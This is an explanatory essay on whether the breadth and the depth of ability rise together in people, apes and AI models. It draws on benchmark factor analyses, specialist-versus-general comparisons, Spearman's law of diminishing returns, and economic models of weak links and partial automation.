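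The dot means we multiply the two lists number by number and add the results. The term *g*₁·*g*₁ is the improvement from training on task 1 alone, and *g*₁·*g*₂ is the effect of adding task 2. Suppose the network has two weights and *g*₁ is (1, 0). If *g*₂ is (0.5, 1), the error on task 1 falls by 1.5η instead of η, so practising task 2 has helped, which is called *transfer*. If *g*₂ is (−2, 1), the error rises by η, because task 2 pushes the shared weight twice as far in the wrong direction as task 1 pushes it in the right one. This is called *interference*. If *g*₂ is (0, 1), the tasks use different weights, so adding task 2 doesn't affect the error on task 1.

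Experiments have found both effects, sometimes in the same system. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2020), Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues trained language models of the same size on between 7 and 100 languages. Adding languages at first helped those with little training text, but beyond a certain number the models got worse overall. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. A larger model recovered some of the loss, as we should expect if the languages were sharing a model's limited capacity.

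Wider coverage can also lower quality at first and then raise it. In *Muppet*, Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues (2021) gave a language model an extra stage of training on many tasks before adapting it to the one they wanted. The extra stage could make the final result worse when it included fewer than about 15 tasks, but beyond that point performance improved as they added more. The model may have picked up the peculiarities of the tasks when there were only a few, while a larger collection mostly reinforced what the tasks had in common. So whether a little more breadth helps or hurts is poor evidence about the effect of a lot more.

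### Specialised and general AI systems on the same task

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a specialist with more general models at writing programs to solve difficult puzzles under a time limit. OpenAI built the specialist, o1-ioi, from o1, a general language model trained to reason at length before it answers. Researchers gave o1-ioi extra training in programming and a hand-designed strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. For each part of a problem, it wrote thousands of candidate programs, grouped those that gave the same outputs and chose which to submit. The later model o3 had no hand-designed contest strategy.

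| Model | Hand-made strategy | Codeforces rating | Olympiad score under the 50-submission limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | No | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi | Yes | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | No | 2724 | 395.64 |

Codeforces is a contest website that rates programmers by their results, much as chess federations rate players. At the Olympiad, o3 scored high enough for a gold medal, while o1-ioi scored well below the gold threshold. The general model had also learned useful habits that no one programmed in, such as writing a slow but simple solution and using it to check a faster one.

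Among the models in the table built on o1, the specialised one was much better. Extra training alone raised its rating from 1673 to 1807, and the hand-made strategy accounted for the rest of the rise to 2214. The general model overtook it only after OpenAI had improved its models and their training in other ways, and the general model had also had a great deal of practice at programming. The result is good evidence that hand-made strategies go out of date, which Goldfeder and colleagues accept, but weak evidence that a model becomes a better programmer by learning other subjects.

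Mathematics contests followed a similar course. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved geometry problems. Together they solved four of the six problems for 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems took up to three days on some problems, whereas human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six.

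A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini solved five of the six problems, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. An experimental general model from OpenAI also solved five, and both scored 35 points, just enough for gold. Aristotle, which Harmonic built for formal mathematics, solved five of the 2025 problems too, so a specialised system could still match the general ones. Gemini had caught up partly through specialised preparation, since DeepMind had given it additional training on mathematical reasoning and access to a collection of good solutions.

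In chess, specialists have kept a much larger advantage. In August 2025, the data-science website Kaggle held a chess tournament for eight general language models, which could not consult a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final by four games to none. Another entrant lost its match because it repeatedly failed to find legal moves, a mistake that a chess engine never makes. All the entrants were clearly weaker than Stockfish, a leading engine that plays far better than any human. Developers have since released much stronger general models, so the gap may have narrowed.

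The weakness doesn't come from the type of neural network. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, on 10 million chess games with positions evaluated by the chess engine Stockfish. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, without looking ahead through possible moves. It was tiny compared with general language models, but it only chose chess moves.

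AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, shows that a general method can produce a very strong specialist. In a 1,000-game chess match, it beat the version of Stockfish it played by 155 wins to 6, with the rest drawn. DeepMind used the same learning procedure for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each. Zhang and colleagues also separate the method from its product when they discuss AI agents. They call a framework generalizable if it produces a good household agent from household data and a good web agent from web data, even if neither agent can do the other's job. A broad method therefore doesn't have to lower the quality of the systems it produces, because each one can still specialize.

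One reason for the difference between these contests is that they require different skills. A contest programmer has to read a problem carefully, think of an approach and notice mistakes. These skills are also useful in mathematics and many other subjects, so practice in one subject is likely to help in the others. To play chess as well as Stockfish, a system has to evaluate huge numbers of positions quickly and accurately, and almost nothing else it might learn would help with that. So breadth can improve quality in a given circumstance until further improvement depends on knowledge that is useful nowhere else.

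Budget size matters too. Goldfeder and colleagues compare a specialist and a generalist with equal resources, as in the comparison between o1 and o1-ioi, but in practice resources are often unequal. A company that can sell a general model to programmers, lawyers and teachers can afford to spend much more on training than one that sells only to programmers. The general model may then outperform the specialist at the specialist's own task, even though a specialist with the same budget would have been better still.

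### Permitting only narrow superhuman AI

Some proposals for regulating AI assume that a system can be very capable without being general. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would bar companies from building systems that exceed humans in all three, but allow many that have only one or two. A program like AlphaFold, which is superhuman in one field and pursues no goals of its own, would remain legal. To enforce this, he proposes strict legal liability for the riskiest systems and would cap computing power at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it.

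If specialists are as good as general systems at the tasks people care about most, such a rule would lose little. Goldfeder and colleagues give this view some support by recommending specialists for science and medicine on grounds of quality alone. Protein structure suits a specialist unusually well because it offers many known examples to learn from and a clear way to check each prediction. If Lenat and Feigenbaum are right, more would be lost in work such as advising a patient with several illnesses and a difficult job, where a good answer may depend on almost anything. Aguirre's proposal reduces this loss by allowing a system to be both broad and highly capable if it has little autonomy, so a doctor could still consult it.

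A regulator would also have to decide which system to judge. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest joining specialists into larger systems where a task needs several of them. Such a system is the big switch again, and with enough specialists it would cover as much as a single general model. A regulator who examined each component separately would approve all of them. The goal Goldfeder and colleagues set for AI research is a system that can quickly learn to exceed humans at any important task. Before it learned anything it might look narrow, but by Chollet's standard, which counts what a system could learn, it would be extremely general. A limit on computing power avoids these questions of definition, but it restricts size instead of breadth, so it would stop a very large specialist and allow a small generalist.

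Narrow systems have their own dangers. Commenters on the 2014 forum post pointed out that a tool good only at designing weapons or viruses could be catastrophic. One argued that being narrow doesn't make a tool safe, because the person using it supplies the general intelligence it lacks. Another thought general systems were still the greater threat, because they can look for the easiest route to power, while a narrow system can try only one. On that view, banning the combination that worries Aguirre would remove the most dangerous systems, but governments would still need to control who can use the narrow ones.

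## Do coverage and quality rise together in people, animals and AI systems?

Training on one task can improve or worsen performance on another, but we can also compare existing minds without asking what caused their differences. If people who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, then those with better results will also reach any given pass mark on more of the tests. Coverage and quality will then rise together across that group, at least over the circumstances that the tests sample.

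### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little obvious in common. Psychologists summarise this pattern with the general factor, *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes the pattern as robust across tests, populations and cultures, and applies the same statistics to AI systems.

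A simple way to extract such a factor is principal component analysis. Researchers first rescale every test so that it has an average of 0 and the same spread. They then look for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible, which they call the first component. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first component captures

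share = (1 + (k − 1) r) / k

If twelve tests all correlate with each other at 0.45, the first component explains about 50% of the variance in scores, the middle of the 40–60% range that Krakauer reports as typical for people. It would still explain 8% if the tests were unrelated, because the first component always explains some of the variance.

A correlation of 0.45 between two tests allows many exceptions. If scores follow a bell curve and we pick two people at random, the one who does better on the first test has about a 65% chance of also doing better on the second, compared with 50% if the tests were unrelated. For a correlation of r, the chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

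As Krakauer points out, psychologists use "general intelligence" for correlations between abilities, not for the number of abilities someone has. The general factor describes these correlations across a population, so it doesn't measure one person's breadth. If everyone in a country lost the ability to read maps, each person's coverage would shrink, but the correlations between all the other tests, and the factor drawn from them, would stay the same. A person's own *g* score doesn't measure breadth either, because it is a weighted sum in which strengths can make up for weaknesses.

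*g* also doesn't have to be a single thing inside the head. The tests would still correlate if each drew on many small abilities and shared some of them with other tests, or if developing one skill in childhood made it easier to develop others. Psychologists have defended both explanations, and the correlations alone aren't enough to decide between them.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

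Spearman also compared typically developing children with children who had special educational needs, and found that abilities correlated less strongly in the typically developing group. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns* is the more general claim that abilities correlate less among more able people. If it is true, skill at mathematics predicts vocabulary less well among very able people than among less able people.

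The broadest evidence for the law comes from *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017), which combined 408 studies published over about a century. On average, tests correlated less with one another and depended less on *g* as ability rose. *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities across the Lifespan* found the same tendency in a representative sample of 6,273 Americans aged 4 to 101.

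*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* reports the size of the effect in 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers divided the children by their verbal reasoning scores and analysed seven other tests. The first component captured 43.6% of the variation among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. By the formula above, those shares correspond to average correlations of roughly 0.34 and 0.26. When researchers divided the children by numerical ability or spatial reasoning instead, the share was again larger among the low scorers, by five to seven percentage points.

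In *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (2025), Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey looked for the effect without dividing children into groups. They used data on 17,979 American children who took tests in up to five areas on seven occasions between kindergarten and fifth grade. Their model allowed the relationship between *g* and each test score to curve. A negative curve means each further step up in *g* adds less to the score than the step before. Of 34 estimates of the curve, 26 were negative, six were indistinguishable from zero and two were positive. The two positive estimates came from the children's first weeks of school. The negative ones were small, between −0.04 and −0.16, whereas the tests' direct dependence on *g* ranged from 0.44 to 0.89.

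Other researchers doubt the law, or at least doubt that these methods can establish it. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman’s law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component was larger in the less able half at every age, but the difference was statistically significant only among the seven-year-olds, and mainly among the girls.

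The design of a test can also create the pattern. If a mathematics test has many easy questions and few hard ones, it separates weak pupils well but gives nearly all the strong ones similar marks. The strong pupils' marks then can't correlate much with anything, even if their real abilities are closely related. In *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* (2021), Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues built three artificial sets of scores that resembled the results of 11,335 military recruits. Only one set contained the effect Spearman described, and a standard modern method could not clearly distinguish it from the other two. The researchers also note that only a little more than half of the studies in an earlier review directly confirmed Spearman's law.

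Bad days can have a similar effect. A child with a fever does badly on every test, which puts her in the low-scoring group and makes that group's scores on different tests look more closely related than they normally would be. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, reproduced the pattern in a simulation by letting something like illness, low motivation or trouble with the language reduce some people's scores.

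The effect probably exists on average, but it is small, and nobody knows how much of it comes from the tests. Even if all of it is real, the correlations among able people are still positive, so it isn't a trade-off. If we pick two of the high-scoring Irish children at random, the one who does better on one test has about a 58% chance of also doing better on another, compared with about 61% for two low scorers.

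### Humans and other apes

Differences between species may follow a different pattern from differences between people. In an Arbital article on general intelligence, Yudkowsky argues that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in the variety of domains they can master. Bees evolved an instinct for building hives, and beavers evolved one for building dams. People have neither instinct, but they can study both structures and design a dam with a honeycomb inside it. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, so Yudkowsky infers that some fairly compact set of differences lets people learn many domains that evolution never prepared them for.

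*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) complicates this picture. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two quantities. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying how someone opened a tube.

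| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks solved | About 68% | About 68% | About 59% |
| Social tasks solved | About 74% | About a third | About a third |

The two-year-old children did better than the chimpanzees on the social tasks but not on the physical ones, which counts against the idea that humans are simply better at everything from an early age. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that these social skills develop early because children need them to learn from other people. A child who can learn from others can later take up algebra or sailing, so an early advantage in social skills alone may lead to very wide coverage in adulthood.

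The results are therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's claim about range, which concerns what humans can go on to learn. The experiment could not test that claim directly, because it used tasks that apes could attempt and children who had not started school. The social comparison may also exaggerate the difference, because the apes had to read the intentions of a human experimenter.

A second analysis of the same data, published in 2010, looked at differences within each species. Among the chimpanzees, one factor covered the spatial tasks and another covered nearly everything else. The children had separate factors for spatial, physical and social tasks. So humans, who eventually develop the wider range of abilities, also had the more differentiated ones, at least at that age and on those tasks. Krakauer mentions evidence of a general factor in mice, which are not known for broad abilities.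 A general factor within a species therefore doesn't indicate how many things its members can do.

### A common factor in AI benchmarks

AI systems show a stronger version of the pattern that Spearman found in people. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. The median correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

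The most recent large analysis, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), used a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. It covered 96 model configurations that had results on all twelve selected benchmarks, where a configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The first component captured 79.4% of the variation, well above the usual figure for people. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, so a model that beats another on one benchmark has about an 80% chance of also beating it on a second.

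Other analyses give quite different figures. Krakauer found that the first component captured 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half. The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of the difference, because the component can reflect only the abilities tested. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, all of which a model can do in text. Zhu left out the only benchmark that required looking at images, because too few models had been tested on it. Epoch AI's collection includes tests of understanding videos, operating a computer and running a factory in a video game. It also lacks many scores, which had to be estimated from similar models.

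Differences in release date also inflate the correlations. If we gave the same tests to a group of five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds, nearly every ability would correlate with nearly every other, because the older children would be better at all of them. Comparisons that span several generations of models have the same problem. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor.

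Researchers can correct for this by comparing each model's performance with that of others its age. Krakauer's first component then fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu used a different measure, the largest factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common. It fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample was too small to rule out no drop. So models of the same age also differ along a general dimension, but less strongly than the raw figures suggest.

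Epoch AI describes two situations that could produce a common factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at superficially unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one and the scores rise together. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. A strong common factor is therefore evidence that coverage and quality have risen together, but not that improving one automatically improved the other.

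### What the common factor leaves out

Epoch AI found a second, only borderline significant component in the remaining variation. It gave positive weight to tasks in which a model acts on its own, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weight to visual tasks and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all made by Anthropic, which explains the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 scored lowest. Epoch AI considers this slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

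Krakauer looks for specialisation by subtracting the first component and examining the correlations that remain. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was −0.24. The subtraction would produce negative correlations like these even without a trade-off. If five tests all correlate equally, removing the first component leaves every pair with a correlation of −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), so models of similar overall strength tended to lean towards one pair or the other.

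Krakauer also reports a change over time that resembles Spearman's law. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months and 64% among those released later, when companies began to train models to reason at length. But the last figure comes from only four models. Models released close together also tend to differ less from each other, which tends to weaken correlations even if the models have not become more specialised.

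Zhu tested how much the smaller factors matter by hiding one benchmark and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a simple average of the others predicted 77% of the variation, and three factors predicted 81%. The three factors beat the average only with the linear methods that fitted best, and did worse than it with methods based on decision trees. A model's average score is therefore enough to predict most of its other results, at least on benchmarks like these.

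Even so, one model need not lead on every benchmark. A new model can lead on many for a time, as Gemini 3 did in late 2025, when Google's results table showed it ahead on nineteen varied benchmarks. But even with a correlation of 0.71, Krakauer's average after correcting for release date, the better of two models on one benchmark would be worse on another about a quarter of the time. With several strong competitors and dozens of benchmarks, different models will almost inevitably lead on different benchmarks.

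Even the format of a question can change how models rank. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh gave models abstract pattern puzzles written in text. When the models chose from eight options, Grok 4 Fast solved 69% of the puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 56% and GPT-5 solved 54%. When they had to write the answer, GPT-5 led with 60.5%, Grok fell to 55.5% and Claude to 38.5%. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning for Grok and Claude, which makes the comparison slightly uneven, but they did so in both formats.

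### Jagged profiles

A *jagged profile* combines very high ability in some domains with very low ability in others. The ten-domain test by Hendrycks and colleagues gives the clearest published example. Each domain contributes at most ten points to the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
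| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both coverage and quality rose from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If a domain counts as covered at five points or more, GPT-4 covered two domains and GPT-5 covered five. Of the 30 points gained, 17 came from domains in which GPT-4 had scored zero, and 13 came from the other domains. But the gap between the best and worst domains also grew, from eight points to ten, because GPT-5 reached full marks in two domains and still scored zero for storing long-term memories.

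That score of zero covers abilities most people take for granted, such as remembering the gist of a story from an earlier occasion or sticking to a correction someone made last week. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that current AI systems are narrower than well-educated people overall, but far smarter at some tasks. Because the score in each domain is capped, it doesn't show how much smarter. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer systems may have filled some of its gaps.

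Haznitrama and colleagues found the same unevenness within single tasks. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already searched. Eleven people scored 0.88 out of 1 on the hard version with pictures, even without a record of their moves. Several models scored close to zero on it, although they could see every previous move. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on the picture version and 0.99 when the researchers described the same boxes in words, which added no information about where the tokens might be. On the abstract pattern puzzles, people instead did worse with text. They solved 81% of the picture puzzles but only about 44% of the text ones, though just nine people tried the text version. The same paper also reports a single, strong general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks.

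The unevenness is even larger when measured by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found that the best models had horizons of an hour or more on many programming and reasoning benchmarks, but about two minutes when operating a computer through its screen. METR thought that poor software tools might partly explain the shorter horizon. Horizons were growing quickly in most of the fields it examined.

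### How both can be true

Systems that score higher on one test can also tend to score higher on others (a strong common factor), even when each system is much better at some tests than others (a jagged profile). Suppose a company releases a new model each year, and we score each one out of 100 on four tests.

| Model | Essays | Mathematics | Reading diagrams | Remembering past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
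| 2024 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 2025 | 65 | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| 2026 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Scores on essays, mathematics and diagrams are perfectly correlated, because a model that is better at one is always better at the other two. A single factor explains all the variation in the table. But every model's scores are uneven across the three tests, and the newest model's are the most uneven in absolute terms. If the pass mark is 50, coverage rises from one test to two in 2025 and stays at two in 2026, although quality continues to improve.

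The factor can't detect the gaps because researchers rescale each test to have an average of 0, which removes any weakness that all the models share. After rescaling, diagrams look no harder for these models than essays do. A test on which every model gets the same score can't correlate with anything, so remembering past conversations drops out of the analysis altogether, as would the long-term memory scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. If METR's time horizons doubled at the same rate in every field, they would also be perfectly correlated across generations, even though a field that started at an hour would always have a horizon 30 times as long as one that started at two minutes.

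People can also have even profiles without a common factor. If everyone in a group scores between 48 and 52 on every test, and the small differences are random, each person is about as good at one thing as at another, but doing better on one test does not predict doing better on the next.

People seem less jagged than AI systems partly because psychologists score them against other people. An average person gets an average score on every test, even when the task is hard for all humans. Almost nobody can multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally in a second, but this doesn't appear as a gap in anyone's profile. It would be one of the largest gaps if we scored people against computer programs.

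## Which brings the larger gain?

The person with skills A, B, C and D can either gain a missing skill by raising A from 0 to 2 or improve existing skills by raising C and D from 2 to 3. Which is better depends on how the four levels are combined. In the table, the geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the levels, and the quadratic mean is the square root of the average of their squares.

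| Aggregation rule | Start: 0, 1, 2, 2 | Fill the gap: 2, 1, 2, 2 | Deepen strengths: 0, 1, 3, 3 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 0 | Fill the gap |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 1.68 | 0 | Fill the gap |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | Tie |
| Quadratic mean | 1.50 | 1.80 | 2.18 | Deepen strengths |
| Maximum | 2 | 2 | 3 | Deepen strengths |

### What one more level is worth

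The rules disagree because each contains a different assumption about the value of an extra level. Suppose the value of a whole profile is the sum of the values of its levels. Let *d*₁ be the value of rising from level 0 to level 1, *d*₂ the value of rising from 1 to 2, and *d*₃ the value of rising from 2 to 3. Filling the gap gains *d*₁ + *d*₂, and deepening gains *d*₃ twice, so filling the gap is better if

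d₁ + d₂ > 2d₃

If each further level is worth less than the last, *d*₃ is smaller than both *d*₁ and *d*₂, so filling the gap brings the larger gain. If each further level is worth more, deepening brings the larger gain. The ordinary average produces a tie because it gives every level the same worth.

The same reasoning applies to longer lists of skills, as long as every skill matters equally and every level takes the same effort. The best skill to practise next is the one whose next level adds the most value. If each level adds less than the one before, this is always the weakest skill, and if each level adds more, it is the strongest skill that can still improve.

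Many skills follow neither pattern. For someone who moves abroad, a few words of the language are worth little, being able to hold a conversation is worth a lot, and a near-native accent adds only a bit more. If those three steps are worth 1, 6 and 2, filling a gap gains 7 and deepening gains 4. For a court interpreter, only the highest level may have any value, in which case only deepening gains anything.

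Even the tie at 1.75 depends on how we number the levels, because the original labels (low, mediocre, high and very high) give an order but no distances. If we number them 0, 5, 8 and 10, filling the gap has the higher average, 7.25 against 6.25. If we number them 0, 1, 4 and 9, deepening has the higher average, 4.75 against 3.25. Anyone who averages ratings like these is assuming how much each step is worth, perhaps without noticing.

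Deepening other skills can gain more than filling the gap in A if the skills make up unequal shares of the work. Suppose the three steps in a skill are worth 5, 3 and 2, so each adds less than the one before. If each skill makes up a quarter of someone's work, filling the gap gains 2 and deepening gains 1. If A makes up only 10% of the work and the other skills 30% each, filling the gap gains 0.8 and deepening gains 1.2. The two gains are equal when A makes up one seventh of the work (about 14%) and the others share the rest equally.

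Time matters too. In the case with equal shares, filling the gap could take twice as long as deepening and still gain as much per hour. In general, the two are equally good uses of an hour when

w_A (d₁ + d₂) / t_fill = (w_C + w_D) d₃ / t_deepen

where *w* is a skill's share of the work and *t* is the time the whole programme takes. The weights depend partly on who else is available. The only doctor on an island has to deal with every illness that occurs there, so all her gaps matter. A surgeon in a large hospital can send most other patients to colleagues, so most of hers hardly matter.

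### When every part must succeed, and when one success is enough

In some jobs, one failure spoils the whole result. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. The standard economic model of such work is the O-ring model, which comes from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. It is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

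Other jobs need only one success. A laboratory looking for a cure may try four approaches and be delighted if any of them works. If the chances of success, *q*₁ to *q*₄, are independent of one another, then

chance that all succeed = q₁ q₂ q₃ q₄

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)(1 − q₄)

Suppose an agent's chances are 20%, 40%, 40% and 60%, and it can improve one of them by ten percentage points.

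| | All four must succeed | One success is enough |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.9% | 88.5% |
| Weakest rises from 20% to 30% | 2.9% | 89.9% |
| Strongest rises from 60% to 70% | 2.2% | 91.4% |

When all four parts must succeed, improving one helps only if the other three also succeed. This is most likely when the improved part is the weakest, because the other three are then the strongest. When one success is enough, improving a part helps only if the other three fail, which is most likely when the improved part is the strongest. The same agent should therefore improve its weakest part for work that needs all four to succeed, and its strongest part for work that needs only one.

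### Weak links

Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that limit the output of a whole process. Suppose a project takes 100 days and a machine can do part of the work instantly. If that part took two days, the same team can now complete only about 2% more projects a year. If the machine covers half the work, output doubles. At 90% it rises tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. Once the machine is very fast at the work it covers, more speed adds almost nothing to output, but each additional percentage point of coverage adds more than the one before.

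So filling one gap may achieve little if others remain. The same is true of the minimum in the four-skills example, where raising A from 0 to 1 raises the minimum to 1, but raising A to 2 adds nothing more until B improves as well.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) applies this to research. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

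In their preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. This gives wider coverage an extra advantage, because productivity at a task grows faster once machines take it over. Markus' Academy's summary, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes about half of past economic growth to automation.

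The same paper projects that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, contrasts these cautious projections with the hopes of AI researchers and company heads. Coey thinks the two camps disagree largely because economists regard weak links as a serious constraint. The arithmetic of weak links is compatible with both views, since it implies small gains while machines cover half of all tasks and enormous gains when they cover nearly all. Much therefore depends on how soon machines can cover the remaining tasks.

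A machine that can do only some tasks can also be valuable if people do the rest. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker with a fixed amount of time and several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, she can spend more time on each of the others. Suppose she has ten hours for five tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time she gives it. If a machine does two of them as well as she did, she has three hours and 20 minutes for each of the others instead of two hours. Their quality rises by two thirds, and the product of all five qualities rises to about 4.6 times what it was. Even if the machine did its two tasks only half as well as she did, the product would still rise by about 16%.

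Gans and Goldfarb's work supports judging the range of tasks that the worker and the machine can handle together. They argue that forecasts which average how exposed each task in a job is to automation overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another. Partial automation can raise workers' income by making the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. They also find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together before it gains anything, even if the machines improve smoothly.

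The location of the gaps also matters. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study jobs whose steps follow a fixed order. Suppose a job has six steps, and one AI system can do steps 1, 2 and 3 while another can do steps 1, 3 and 5. Both cover half the job, but the first requires one handover between machine and person, while the second requires five. Teaching the second system to do step 2 would remove two handovers, but making it better at step 1 would remove none.

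*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* finds that the steps AI carries out tend to come in unbroken runs, and that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the one next to it. Jobs use AI less when the steps suited to it are scattered. The paper adds that firms can automate a whole run of steps at once, so making AI able to do a missing step in the middle of a run may be worth much more than making it able to do one elsewhere.

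### Discovery

In research, finding something a second time is usually worth much less than finding it first. In an argument about why modern science seems to have so few geniuses, one commenter in *Superintelligence 5* asked, "How many times do you expect general relativity to be invented?" A thousand physicists who can each reproduce known results contribute less than one who finds a new theory.

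The level a new result requires can also rise over time. Another commenter described working on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The early experiments that earned a Nobel Prize were fairly simple apart from the insight behind them. Some years later, a publishable experiment involved placing a layer of boron nitride between two sheets of graphene without a short circuit, attaching wires in exact places, and then destroying the material underneath. An experimenter at level 2 could have made discoveries in the early years but almost none later. In a mature field, nearly all the value may therefore come from the highest level, which favours deepening.

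But a discovery also depends on other work succeeding. Einstein needed mathematical tools and physical results that other people had produced. Chemists looking for a new medicine need only one good molecule among thousands, but it must then pass every safety test and someone must be able to manufacture it. Even a very intelligent drug designer would have to wait years to find out what a drug does to patients. A mind that is excellent at the search and poor at everything else would need partners for the rest.

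An AI may need to excel at only one thing to help someone do harm. Jones points out that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking a single link can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help a criminal attack the financial system, even if it is useless at most other work. Weak links can therefore delay the benefits of an AI with uneven abilities without delaying its dangers.

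### An average that penalises gaps

All five rules in the first table belong to one family of formulas, the generalised means. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

An exponent *p* of 1 gives the ordinary average, and 2 gives the quadratic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. With very large negative or positive exponents, it approaches the minimum or the maximum. A perfectly even profile scores higher than an uneven one with the same average when *p* is below 1, and lower when *p* is above 1.

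Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies this family to the ten-domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues. Fourati objects to their use of an ordinary average, arguing that general intelligence requires competence in every essential domain. The proposed measure averages *M* over all exponents from −1 to 1.

| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 27% | 58% |
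| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the whole range | 7% | 24% |

Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is a point higher than the total of the domain scores given earlier, but this makes little difference.

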